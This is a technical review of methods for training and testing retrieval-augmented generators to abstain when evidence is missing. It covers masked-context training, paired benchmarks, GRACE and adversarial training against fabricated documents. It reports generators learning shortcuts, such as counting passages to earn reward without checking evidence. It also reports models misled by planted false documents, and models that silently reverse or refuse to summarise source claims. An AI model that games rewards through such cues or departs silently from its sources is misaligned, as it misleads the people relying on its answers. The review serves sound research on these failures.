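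These gains come from a retriever that the team deliberately weakened, because intact retrievers often do too well on these question sets for an improvement to be visible. They took a small Granite embedding model with twelve layers, reset the last two to random values, and then trained the whole model for one pass through the data. In the December version, they instead describe keeping only the first ten layers and reinitialising them.

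Weakening the retriever is a legitimate way to compare two kinds of training data, but it doesn't show that an intact retriever would gain close to 11 points. Given the team's reason for weakening it, an intact one almost certainly would not on these question sets. The team could instead have made the task harder by having the retriever search a full index, which would leave room for improvement without damaging the model. The December test on HotpotQA gave each question a pool of only 36 negatives, 21 of them artificial confounders, whereas the retriever of Lewis and colleagues had to search all of Wikipedia.

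The test may also favour the new method. The final scores are averages across three validation sets, two of which use negatives with randomly hidden tokens or sentences. The description includes no masking of the positives. A retriever could therefore do well on those two sets by giving lower scores to documents with missing text.

In Merlin-Arthur training, Merlin and Morgana hide different amounts of text in the retriever's training passages, unlike in the generator's. The positives have 0%, 30% or 60% hidden and the Morgana negatives have 60% or 80%, so a passage with more missing text is more likely to be labelled negative. The retriever could learn this cue, which would be useless in a real index because the documents there have no hidden sentences.

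The missing-text cue is unlikely to explain the whole gain. On SQuAD, the team found that Merlin and Morgana versions together worked better than Morgana versions alone, even though Merlin's masked positives make missing text a less reliable sign of a negative. The validation data also suggests a broader effect. Compared with the baseline, the new training lowered the similarity of both ordinary negatives and confounders, while the similarity of correct documents stayed high. Separate scores for the validation set with unmasked documents would show how much of the gain carries over to them.

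Another run on SQuAD used masks from the generator before Merlin-Arthur training. This is the most relevant comparison for deciding whether to train Arthur first, but the discussion accompanying the plot covers only the benefit of combining Merlin and Morgana.

### Documents that contain half of the evidence

A Morgana version can be useful even when it is insufficient. In the contract example, the version without the deadline keeps the rule that notice must be in writing. A lawyer would want that rule, because notice given on time but by telephone would fail. The procedure still uses this version as a negative because Arthur cannot answer the question from it alone.

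For questions with several steps, this could teach the retriever to reject passages it needs. Take the earlier question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. If Morgana hides the sentence about the novel, the rest of the document may still identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut, but Arthur abstains and the version becomes a negative. In a large index, the two facts will often be in different documents, and the retriever has to find both. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, which trains for questions of this kind, avoids the problem because its negatives never include a passage that contains part of the evidence.

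The loss partly limits the damage, because it compares documents with one another and doesn't require every negative to rank at the bottom. With τ = 0.05 and the complete document at .80, an incomplete one at .55 has a share of less than 1%, so training barely lowers its score any further. It would still rank far above the soup recipe at .20, and a retriever that returns five documents might well include it.

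Recall@1 cannot show how serious the problem is, because it only measures whether the retriever ranks one complete document first. A better test would use multi-step questions whose facts are in separate documents and count how often the top five results include all of those documents. If Merlin-Arthur training lowered that count, the team could give incomplete versions a middle grade to teach the retriever to rank them below the complete document but above unrelated ones.

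## Pairing and balancing answerable and unanswerable contexts

A developer can train a generator to abstain when evidence is missing by building answerable and unanswerable contexts before training and rewarding the generator for telling them apart. This is simpler than using Merlin and Morgana. The developer must decide where the unanswerable contexts come from and how many to use, and a bad choice on either can leave the generator worse than it was before training.

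### The same question with and without its evidence

In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built PFaithBench, a test set that pairs every question with two contexts. One contains the evidence, and the other is nearly the same text without it. For example, one question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient context mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one is the same paragraph without "in Massachusetts in 1852".

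The set has 3,344 pairs of answerable and unanswerable contexts. For 1,000 multi-step questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, the team replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one. For single-step questions, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the evidence, and two postgraduate students rejected rewrites that still supported an answer. They kept 762 of 1,000 rewrites from SQuAD and 791 of 1,000 from ConFiQA. Each of the 791 gives two pairs because ConFiQA passages come in a true and a false version.

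| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over-answering | Insufficient contexts on which the model gives any answer |
| Over-abstention | Sufficient contexts on which the model abstains |
| Leakage | Insufficient contexts on which the model gives the reference answer |
| Decision accuracy | Pairs on which the model answers, rightly or wrongly, with the evidence and abstains without it |
| Strict paired accuracy | Pairs on which the model answers correctly with the evidence and abstains without it |

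A generator that outputs "no, too late" whether or not the context includes the ten-day clause fails both paired measures and adds to leakage. Over-answering is the complement of strict soundness, except that these contexts were not chosen to mislead a particular model.

Scoring answerable and unanswerable contexts separately can hide how rarely a model handles both versions of the same question. On the multi-step questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.8% correctly with the evidence and abstained on 43.4% without it, but did both on only 30.0%. If the two abilities were unrelated, the figure would be 32.0%. A correct answer with the evidence is therefore almost no indication that the model would abstain without it.

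The larger edition of MuSiQue already pairs answerable questions with unanswerable counterparts, and *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes unsolvable versions of language puzzles by deleting a single example, so paired tests are not entirely new. PFaithBench is useful mainly because it covers several kinds of question and many models.

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, counting 12 Qwen models twice because each ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompt told the models to use only the context and to write "I don't know" if it was insufficient. They report that 35 of the 39 over-answered much more than they over-abstained, although their printed averages show this for only 34. Reasoning often increased over-answering. Qwen3.6-27B over-answered on 28% of insufficient contexts without reasoning and 57% with it. But Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 32% to 17% with reasoning, which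 also gave it the highest strict paired accuracy of all the models, at 64%.

The team treats leakage as a sign that the model used its parametric knowledge, but this is doubtful for the multi-step questions because the remaining passages may still contain the answer. In the *Armageddon in Retrospect* example, replacing the passage that identifies Kurt Vonnegut would leave the satirical novel's title in the context, so a model could give it without using parametric knowledge. After training on answerable contexts only, Llama-3.1-8B gave the reference answer on 53% of the insufficient multi-step contexts. It did so on only 13% of the SQuAD contexts, where the rewriting removes the answer itself. Much of the multi-step leakage may therefore come from guessing based on the text.

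### When the source gives away the label

The training experiments used GRPO, with the following rewards.

| Context | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the contexts. In the paired version, they trained the model on both an answerable and an unanswerable context for each question, using a balanced pool of multi-step and single-step questions. In the other two, all the answerable examples came from one kind of question and all the unanswerable ones from the other. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

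| Training contexts | Test questions | Correct with evidence | Abstains without it | Strict paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | Multi-step | 73.8% | 43.4% | 30.0% |
| Paired | Multi-step | 76.4% | 81.9% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step answerable, single-step unanswerable | Multi-step | 81.8% | 36.6% | 27.4% |
| Single-step answerable, multi-step unanswerable | Multi-step | 0.0% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
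| None (before training) | Single-step | 73.4% | 54.6% | 39.5% |
| Paired | Single-step | 86.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| Multi-step answerable, single-step unanswerable | Single-step | 32.3% | 98.6% | 31.5% |
| Single-step answerable, multi-step unanswerable | Single-step | 91.6% | 16.8% | 14.7% |

When answerable and unanswerable examples come from different sources, a model can, without checking for evidence, earn nearly the full reward for deciding whether to answer. A multi-step context consists of several Wikipedia passages, while a SQuAD context is one paragraph. If every answerable example has several passages and every unanswerable one has a single paragraph, the model can tell them apart by counting passages. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have learned something close to this rule, since its behaviour reversed when the sources were swapped.

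The ConFiQA results suggest that the cue was the form of the question or context, not its subject or the particular dataset. No ConFiQA question appeared in training, but its contexts are single passages like SQuAD's. On the true versions, the model that had learned to answer single-step questions answered 91% correctly with the evidence and abstained on only 17% without it. The model that had learned to abstain on single-step questions abstained on 94% of the insufficient contexts.

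A developer could easily make the mistake of taking answerable examples from a company's contracts and unanswerable ones from a public set such as SQuAD2.0. The generator could then learn to answer whenever the text looks like a contract, and it would still score well on a test built from the same two sources.

Other models were less vulnerable to mismatched data. Qwen3-4B's strict paired accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 32.9% to 45.5% with one mismatched set, 47.3% with the other, and 60.5% with paired contexts. Paired contexts gave the best strict paired accuracy for all four models on all four parts of the benchmark, including the false ConFiQA passages, where accuracy on the original facts is not the aim.

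The experiment doesn't show that each question needs both a sufficient and an insufficient context. In the paired set, unlike the mismatched sets, both labels occur for every question and every source. The shortcut would also disappear if a developer gave half of the HotpotQA questions a sufficient context and the other half an insufficient one. Pairing might still help by removing cues in the wording of individual questions. Testing the effect of pairing alone would require a set with balanced sources and unpaired questions.

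Some training labels may also be wrong, because people checked the rewritten test passages but not the training passages. They rejected 24% of the SQuAD rewrites in the test set, so a similar share of the 1,997 SQuAD contexts labelled insufficient in the training pool may still have contained the evidence. Training would then penalise correct answers that the text supports, as it does when Morgana misses the evidence and only abstention is rewarded. Paired training still worked well, which suggests that a moderate number of wrong labels is tolerable.

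### How many unanswerable contexts to use

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of answerable contexts. For Llama-3.1-8B on the multi-step questions, the results were as follows.

| Answerable share | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% | 84.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 12.1% | 47.9% |
| 50% | 17.8% | 13.6% | 59.1% |
| 75% | 36.1% | 5.9% | 49.4% |
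| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

An even split works best, and the extremes are useless. Shares between 25% and 75% all work fairly well, and over-answering does not rise steadily across that range, so differences of a few points between neighbouring shares may be noise. Merlin-Arthur training gives three quarters of its weight to versions that usually call for an answer, but its loss works differently, so the 75% row is only a rough comparison.

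Qwen3-4B reached 46.4% strict paired accuracy on multi-step questions with the even split, compared with 60.5% in the earlier experiment with paired contexts. The paper doesn't explain the gap. If the even split used unpaired questions, the gap would be evidence for pairing, but different amounts of data or ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

*Omni-Persona* (2026) found a much harsher trade-off in a model that handles images and sound as well as text. As the training mix went from only answerable examples to about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable ones, correct abstention rose from 0.6% to 63.0%, but recall on answerable questions fell from 43.0% to 24.3%. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both with paired contexts, so abstention can increase without reducing correct answers, though developers can't assume it will.

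The reward affects the balance as much as the data does. Suppose the generator thinks the evidence is sufficient with probability s, and would answer correctly with probability c if it is. Under the rewards above, answering earns sc − (1 − s) on average and abstaining earns 1 − 2s, so answering pays when

s > 2/(3 + c)

Zhang and colleagues also tried a symmetric reward, in which a wrong answer to a sufficient context costs as much as an abstention. Answering then pays only when

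s > 1/(1 + c)

For a capable generator, the two thresholds are close (0.51 and 0.53 at c = 0.9). But for a question the generator would get right only one time in ten, they are 0.65 and 0.91, so the symmetric reward makes a weak generator abstain unless it is almost certain that the context contains the evidence. It then gets little practice in answering.

The choice of reward made little difference when half the contexts were answerable. Llama-3.1-8B reached 77% strict paired accuracy on the true ConFiQA passages with the original reward and 76% with the symmetric one. With 25% answerable contexts, it reached 67% with the original reward but 1% with the symmetric one, which conflicts with the team's view that the effect of the answerable share is robust to the choice of reward. In that 1% run, the model abstained on about half of the sufficient contexts and answered nearly all the rest wrongly.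 The thresholds help explain the abstentions, but the wrong answers look more like the result of a training run that broke down.

### Imitating what a retriever returns

When a retriever misses a passage, it returns another one in its place. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds training contexts that imitate this by running five search methods on each question. The methods range from one that always finds the supporting passages to one that picks passages at random, and each returns five passages.

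For each search method, the program splits the questions at random into two halves. In one half, it adds any missing supporting passages in place of the lowest-ranked ones. In the other, it replaces any supporting passages with distractors, which are passages on related or unrelated topics that don't support the answer. The number of passages stays the same, and the others keep their order. If the five splits are independent, 15 out of 16 questions get both kinds of context at least once, even though the method doesn't deliberately pair them.

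Mixing search methods matters because a generator, like a retriever, learns little from obviously irrelevant passages. The team tested a naive alternative in which answerable contexts held only supporting passages and unanswerable ones held only randomly chosen distractors. On HotpotQA, correct abstention was 59.8% with this alternative and 66.2% with the full method. The evidence the model quoted overlapped with the annotated evidence by 45% and 70%, respectively.

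Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that the unanswerable text should be realistic in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. They left the language models unchanged and trained small classifiers to predict, from a model's internal state, whether a passage answers a question. The unanswerable training examples either kept their related passage or had none. On SQuAD2.0, the classifiers trained with the passages were better at ranking answerable inputs above unanswerable ones, and for Qwen2.5-7B the chance of ranking a random pair correctly rose from 92.3% to 94.7%. But on a second dataset, a classifier given only word counts also did better when trained with the passages, so part of such a gain can come from text length.

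GRACE's reward has stages, and an output must pass each stage to earn the next part.

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient | 0.5 |
| Correct judgement that it is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correct judgement that it is sufficient | 1.5 plus a content score |

The content score, R, measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the references. After declaring the evidence insufficient, the model may still answer from memory with a warning, but that answer doesn't affect the reward. By the same calculation as before, treating the evidence as sufficient gives the higher expected reward when s is greater than 1/(2 + R). For an expected content score of 1, the threshold is only one third, so the reward favours answering from the evidence even though the data is balanced.

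The team used a variant of GRPO to train a separate generator on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested it on 500 others. The retriever found all the supporting passages for 296 of the test questions and missed at least one for the other 204. The last column of the table is the mean of the other two, so a generator that always abstained would score 50% there.

| Generator | Correct when answerable | Abstains when unanswerable | Mean |
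|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, TrustAlign training | 11.5% | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| ARENA-8B | 87.8% | 0.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, examples in the prompt | 89.5% | 60.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training on GRACE's contexts | 87.5% | 50.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 88.9% | 44.6% | 66.7% |

TrustAlign and ARENA are earlier training methods that failed in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues attribute ARENA's failure to a reward that does not account for missing evidence. The same Qwen model with three worked examples in its prompt is a much stronger baseline than either. GRACE beat it by 3.7 points, and its advantage in abstention was 11 questions out of 204. For Llama, ordinary supervised training on the same contexts did slightly better than GRACE's reinforcement learning. The team ran each setting once, so it is hard to say how much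 of these small differences is chance.

GRACE helped more on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, where it raised Qwen3-4B's mean score from 60.5% to 74.6% and its correct abstention rate from 42% to 75%. The gain did not clearly carry over between datasets. A model trained on QASPER scored 75.1% on the HotpotQA test, about the same as the prompted model.

Forcing a balance between answerable and unanswerable contexts had mixed effects. When the test used the embedding retriever that had supplied some of the training passages, the Qwen model did slightly better without balancing (79.7% against 78.9%). With a retriever it had not encountered, it did better with balancing (79.0% against 76.2%). These are again single runs, but they give some reason to balance the data if the retriever may later be replaced.

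Training is cheap, at about 32 GPU hours per run. The main cost is annotation, because GRACE needs labels for the passages that support the answer and the evidence sentences within them. HotpotQA supplies both, but a company with a few thousand contracts would have to pay lawyers to label them. Zhao and colleagues list this dependence on annotation as a limitation.

### Over-abstention and harder positive examples

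A generator can also learn to abstain too much. Park, Cho and Lee (2026) encountered this problem in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, where they trained a searcher and a generator together. The searcher runs up to four searches and passes the results to the generator, which may answer or write "unknown". The generator earns a point for a correct answer when the evidence is sufficient and for abstaining when it isn't. The searcher earns a point only if it finds sufficient evidence and the generator answers, which trains it to find evidence that the generator can use.

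The generator can earn a point more easily by abstaining than by answering. When the evidence is insufficient, it only has to write "unknown", but when the evidence is sufficient, it has to accept the text and also get the answer right. If s is the probability that the evidence is sufficient and c is the probability of answering correctly when it is, answering has the higher expected reward when s is greater than 1/(1 + c), the same threshold as under the symmetric reward. A generator that answers half of the answerable questions correctly should therefore abstain unless it is at least two-thirds sure that the evidence is sufficient.

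The remedy is to add hard positive examples, which are sufficient contexts mixed with irrelevant or weakly related text. The program takes evidence that contains the answer, retrieves 15 passages for the original question and drops any that are already in the evidence. It then appends three of the lowest-ranked remaining passages. In the contract example, this would add clauses on warranties and late payment to a file that already contains the ten-day deadline. The correct answer stays the same, so the generator loses its reward if it abstains because of the added passages.

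Park and colleagues give a simple model of why this works. Each context has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the generator answers whenever the difficulty is below some threshold. Suppose no sufficient context in training is harder than 0.4. Raising the threshold above 0.4 then makes the generator answer more insufficient contexts but no more sufficient ones, which lowers the reward, so the best threshold is 0.4 or lower. If training includes enough sufficient contexts harder than 0.4, and the generator can answer them, the best threshold rises. Park and colleagues treat the ability to answer as fixed and don't prove that training will reach the best threshold, but their model explains why adding more easy sufficient contexts would not help.

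Without the hard positives, the generator more often abstained when it should have answered. Its average exact-match score over seven question sets fell from 47.2% to 44.6%, with the largest drop, 5.3 points, on 2WikiMultihopQA. The generator could not abstain in those final tests, so its scores fell because its answers were worse. Hard positives also give the generator practice in reading cluttered text and add examples to each update. The experiment doesn't separate these benefits from the benefit of reducing unnecessary abstention.

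The abstentions that remained after training were mostly sensible. When forced to answer the questions on which it had abstained, Qwen3-8B was right 11% of the time, compared with 54% on the questions it had originally answered.

This matters for Merlin-Arthur training because Merlin makes the answerable contexts easier. Only the original contexts surround the evidence with distracting text, and they have half the weight of Merlin's versions. Arthur might therefore learn to associate clutter with Morgana and abstain too readily on long, messy files. Adding unrelated passages to some of the original contexts would be an easy precaution.

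### Fixed contexts or fresh masks

The table compares the three approaches with Merlin-Arthur masks.

| Source of unanswerable contexts | Labels needed | Adaptation to the generator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFaithBench pairs | Supporting passages, or the answer and a model to rewrite the text | None | Irrelevant passages and traces of rewriting give away the label |
| GRACE's substitutions | Supporting passages and evidence sentences | None | Replacement passages are too obviously irrelevant |
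| Failed searches in Park and colleagues' method | The reference answer | Indirect, through the searcher | A search for the answer string labels the evidence wrongly |
| Morgana's masks | The reference answer | Direct, through the generator's probabilities | Gaps in the text become a cue, or the evidence stays visible |

Masks have a clear advantage when nobody has annotated the evidence. Park and colleagues also avoid annotation, but they count a search as sufficient if a document contains the reference answer. Morgana doesn't need that match, so she can also handle yes-or-no questions like the one about the contract.

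Fixed contexts add less time to training and are easier to inspect. A developer makes them once, can have people check a sample, and can reuse them for several models. Morgana's sentence masks, by contrast, lengthen every training step by half or more. Searching during training also adds time, because the searcher has to run again for every batch and the generator has to assess the evidence after each search.

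The main argument for the extra effort is that the contexts can adapt during training. After training on the paired contexts, Llama-3.1-8B still over-answered on 18% of the insufficient multi-step contexts. Fresh masks could in principle concentrate on whatever still misleads it, but Morgana's masks become less informative late in training, when that would be most useful. Failed searches adapt more naturally, because the gaps become rarer as the searcher improves and always come from real searches.

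Nobody has trained the same generator on the same questions with each of these sources and compared the results. That comparison is needed because Deiseroth and colleagues compare Merlin-Arthur training with standard fine-tuning, which on HotpotQA includes no unanswerable contexts. Training on paired contexts made without masks raised Llama-3.1-8B's abstention on questions with unanswerable contexts from 43% to 82%. A large gain over standard fine-tuning could therefore come just from including some unanswerable contexts in training.

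A fair comparison would give every method the same number of answerable and unanswerable contexts, the same reward and the same computing time. It would test them on passages from a real retriever, as Zhao and colleagues did, because masked test passages would favour the generator trained on masks. Adding hard positives to both the fixed contexts and the masks would show whether Merlin's tidy versions make Arthur too cautious.

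## Removing evidence compared with inserting false evidence

The training methods described so far vary whether a context contains the evidence, but the evidence is normally true. Morgana only hides text, although Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues describe it in their abstract as injecting misleading context.

Training with hidden sentences helps prepare Arthur for files that lack a clause or contain only one of the two facts a question needs, but not for files that contain a false clause. Suppose someone has altered the contract to allow 20 working days for notice. Arthur compares 15 with 20 and answers "in time". Training on Merlin versions encourages this because it rewards answering from whatever deadline is visible. A genuine clause that the parties have since replaced has the same effect.

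Parcalabescu mentions that generators struggle when two retrieved documents contradict each other, but masking tends to remove the contradiction. Suppose the retriever returns both the current ten-day clause and an old 20-day one, and the correct answer is "no, too late". Merlin hides the old clause because that makes the correct answer more likely, and Morgana hides the current clause because that makes "in time" more likely. Only the original context, which has a quarter of the weight in the loss, trains Arthur to choose between the two clauses.

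The Morgana version in this example may even do harm. Its text clearly supports "in time", but the loss trains Arthur to abstain or answer "too late". Another contract in the training set may really allow 20 days, and the correct answer for the same wording would then be "in time". Unless a date or some other detail shows that the clause is outdated, Arthur has no consistent rule to learn.

### How much damage a false document does

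In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave six models health questions, each with a single document. The document was an accurate page, a harmful page written by a person, or a fake written by a language model. For the most effective kind of fake, called "Liar", the language model received only the question, its description and the wrong conclusion to argue for. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the medical consensus on 27 questions about general treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy.

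| Model | No document | Helpful document | Harmful page by a person | "Liar" document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |

For Llama-3 8B, 0.4% is one correct answer for 229 documents. The larger models did hardly any better, so size alone doesn't remove this weakness. The models were harder to mislead on 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments. With a "Liar" document, GPT-5 still agreed with the consensus 31% of the time and Llama-3 8B 19%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models harder on COVID misinformation than on home remedies.

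These are worst cases, because the false document was the only one in the context. The models stayed much closer to the consensus when helpful evidence was also present, and the order of the documents made little difference with GPT-4.1.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered passages after retrieval by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. A compressed Llama 3.1 8B lost 36% of its previously correct answers when one of three passages was altered, 54% when two were, and 72% when all three were. When an alteration rule found nothing to change, the loss was 0.4%. In many of the lost answers the model abstained, and with all three passages altered, only 15% of answers repeated a false detail. The study covers one small model and 37 questions, so the exact rates matter less than the overall pattern.

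A control in the same study helps explain the pattern. The prompt told the model to answer only from the context. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer 84% of the questions correctly with no context. Merlin-Arthur training aims for this kind of abstention, which would score perfectly under strict soundness. But a model that ignores its own knowledge has nothing to check a false passage against. Fasolino also found that accuracy with clean retrieved passages was only 78%, so retrieval slightly lowered accuracy on these well-known facts even without tampering.

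### Training against fabricated documents

An obvious remedy is to put false documents into the training data. In *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), one language model, the attacker, writes false documents, and another, the generator, learns to answer correctly despite them. Unlike Morgana, the attacker has its own parameters and improves through training.

The generator first goes through ordinary fine-tuning on tasks that include answering from a single document, answering with no document, and picking out the document that holds the answer. The two models then train in rounds.

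1. The attacker receives a question and a genuine retrieved document as an example of style, and writes several false documents.
2. The generator reads each false document alone, and the program measures its perplexity on the correct answer. Perplexity is one divided by the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so a document that leaves the correct answer at .50 scores 2 and one that leaves it at .02 scores 50.
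3. The documents with the highest and lowest perplexity form a pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one output over another, makes the attacker more likely to write documents like the more damaging one.
4. The program mixes the false documents with the genuine ones, shuffles the list and trains the generator on it.

In the notation used earlier for cross-entropy, the generator's loss is:

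L = CE(attacked list, correct) + α × KL(clean list ‖ attacked list)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's answer probabilities move when the false documents are inserted, and is zero if they don't move. Suppose the generator gives "too late" a probability of .90 and "in time" .10 with the clean list, but .40 and .60 with the attacked one. The cross-entropy is 0.92, and the divergence is .90 × ln(.90/.40) + .10 × ln(.10/.60), or 0.55. With α at its usual value of 0.2, the total is 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.55, or 1.03.

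In the test, the generator received five retrieved documents and five that another language model had fabricated. The figures are the shares of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Generator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, before training | 23.6% | 29.6% | 8.5% |
| After the initial fine-tuning | 46.3% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| After two rounds against the attacker | 54.2% | 59.8% | 47.3% |
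| The same, without the KL term | 46.9% | 58.8% | 43.7% |
| RAAT 7B, an earlier method | 48.1% | 60.6% | 45.1% |

The largest gain comes before the attacker is introduced, and some of it is due to format, since a chat model that answers in full sentences fails an exact-match test. The rounds against the attacker add about eight points on Natural Questions and two on each of the other sets. Nearly all of the gain on Natural Questions depends on the KL term; without it, training on lists that contain false documents achieved very little there. Too much weight on the term also hurts; at α = 0.5, the score on Natural Questions fell to 44.4% after two rounds and 41.7% after three.

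The resistance partly carried over to false documents written by other models. When the much larger Llama 3 70B wrote the test documents, three rounds of training raised the Natural Questions score from 41.4% to 46.3%. RetRobust, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to handle irrelevant passages, scored 49.1% on the same test. These models are old now, and the result is best read as early evidence that this kind of training can produce modest gains.

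Zhu and colleagues assume that the list always includes a genuine document with the answer, so their generator never learns to abstain. If the retriever has missed the ten-day clause and returned only a false one, the loss still rewards "too late", even though the generator could produce that answer only by guessing or from memory. ATM therefore doesn't address missing evidence, as Morgana's masks do, and its initial practice in answering without documents encourages the generator to answer without evidence, which those masks are supposed to discourage.

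The results also don't show how the generator recognises a false document. It might detect a conflict with the other documents, detect the style of machine-written text, or rely on a memorised answer. In one of the published examples, the question is which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars*. Many models can answer this without any document, and the attacker's early attempts were recognisable as false because they cited rumours and unverified sources. A forged contract clause may contain no such clue, and no model will have memorised the real clause.

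### Following the passage or telling the truth

Some developers would not want the generator to resist false evidence. If a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and a user asks which city it is in, the right answer is "Madrid" on a faithfulness test, because it follows the passage, but "Paris" on a robustness test, because it is true.

| Answer | Faithfulness test | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
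| "Madrid" | Right | Wrong |
| "Paris" | Wrong | Right |
| "The passage says Madrid, but the tower is in Paris" | Right, if the test allows a separate correction | Right, if the test allows more than the bare answer |
| Abstention | Wrong, because the passage settles the question | Wrong, if only the true answer counts |

PFaithBench, the paired test by Zhang and colleagues, applies the faithfulness rule to its false passages, while ATM and the health study apply the robustness rule. A generator that improves on one kind of test can therefore get worse on the other without any change in its ability to read passages.

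In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that a summary should report a controversial claim as written, and that a program extracting clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported even if they conflict with medical knowledge. Silently correcting the source in such tasks is an error, because the reader wants to know what the document says.

Zahraei and colleagues' test set has 940 pairs of documents, identical except that one contains a claim models tend to accept and the other contains a conflicting one. Every model they tested summarised the conflicting version less faithfully. The gap was 7 percentage points for Llama-3.1 8B, 26 for the 70B version and 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Preference training widened the gap, which in Tulu-3 8B rose from 6 points after supervised training to 26 after DPO. The researchers suspect that the preference data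 penalises repeating a harmful claim much more than summarising badly.

How a model departs from its source matters as much as how often it does so. On safety-related documents with conflicting claims, Tulu-3 70B after DPO reversed the claim without saying so in 47% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet did this in 1% of cases but refused to write a summary in 47%. Gemma-3 27B summarised the claim faithfully and added a separate disclaimer in 24%. Zahraei and colleagues count this last response as faithful, and it is the best of the three for readers because they learn both what the document claims and that the claim is doubtful.

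Models follow false documents almost completely in the health study but rewrite them without saying so in this one. The tasks differ, since one asks for an answer and the other for a summary, but the models' prior knowledge probably matters too. Zahraei and colleagues found little or no gap on subjective topics, where models have no firm view, and the models in the health study resisted false documents best on COVID-19, which had received the most public attention. If prior knowledge does matter, generators are most likely to accept a false passage on subjects they know almost nothing about, such as private contracts.

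In Merlin-Arthur training, following the text and telling the truth lower the loss equally, because the reference answer in its question sets is normally both true and supported by the passage. The information bound doesn't depend on whether the text is true either. To train for one of these aims, a developer could change "ten working days" to "20" in some of the contracts. Changing the reference answer to "in time" would then teach Arthur to follow the text, while leaving it at "too late" would teach Arthur to keep the true answer despite the text. Mixing the two kinds of example without any signal of which applies would teach Arthur to be unsure between the two answers, because identical contexts would have different labels.

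### Deciding how far to trust the sources

The developer therefore has to decide how far the documents can be trusted before choosing the training data. In an archive of signed contracts that few people can edit, the generator should rely on the text over its general knowledge of notice periods. Masked versions suit this case, as do altered contracts whose reference answers are changed to match. For an index of web pages, which anyone can write, the training data should include false documents. Some of those contexts should contain no genuine evidence, with abstention as the correct response, because ATM does not cover that case.

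Even trustworthy archives contain superseded documents. The developer needs a rule for which version prevails, such as the latest signed amendment, and the retriever has to pass on the dates and signatures that the rule depends on. Training examples should show the old and new clauses together. It would make sense to mask a clause and its amendment as one unit, so that Merlin and Morgana either keep both or hide both.

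A system that searches contracts and the web together needs both behaviours. The prompt could label each passage with its source, and the correct answer to an altered passage could depend on that label. The label wouldn't reveal to Arthur whether Merlin or Morgana prepared a version, as long as each source appears equally often in both players' versions. It is also available in real use, unlike the player's name.

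The developer must also decide what the generator may do with its own knowledge when that knowledge conflicts with a trusted passage. Letting the generator add a separate note, as Gemma-3 sometimes did, keeps the source's claim intact and warns the reader of the conflict. But tests that require an exact short answer would penalise the note, so the scoring has to change along with the training.

No choice of training data will let a generator detect a competent forgery of a private clause. If the forged contract reads exactly like a genuine 20-day contract, and nothing else in the context contradicts it, Arthur gets the same input in both cases and must give the same answer. Protection has to come from controls on who can edit the archive and checks on signatures and versions before the text reaches the generator.

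## How to test whether a trained model relies on its passages

A developer can test whether a generator relies on its context by changing the context and comparing the answers. Accuracy on complete contexts is not enough to show reliance, because the generator may answer correctly from memory or by guessing.

### The deletion test

1. Ask each question with the intact context and keep the questions that the generator answers correctly.
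2. Remove the deciding evidence and ask again.
3. Restore the evidence, remove about the same amount of irrelevant text as a control, and ask again.
4. Repeat all three conditions several times with the same prompt and settings.

In the contract example, step 2 removes the ten-day clause and step 3 removes the sentence about invoices. Someone has to check that the remaining text no longer answers the question, because the deadline may also appear in a heading, an annex or another retrieved document.

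Deleting the sentence from the file is better than masking it inside the model, because a generator may have learned during Merlin-Arthur training to recognise the gaps that masks leave.

The control is necessary because any cut shortens the context and may make it read oddly. If the generator also abstains when only the invoice sentence is missing, then abstaining when the deadline is missing is weak evidence that it was using the deadline. The test needs to be repeated because most generators sample their words with some randomness, so a single abstention may be due to chance.

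The table covers questions that the generator answers correctly with the intact context.

| Evidence removed | Irrelevant text removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Correct | The answer depended on the evidence, and the generator abstains without it |
| Wrong | Correct | The answer depended on the evidence, but the generator guesses without it |
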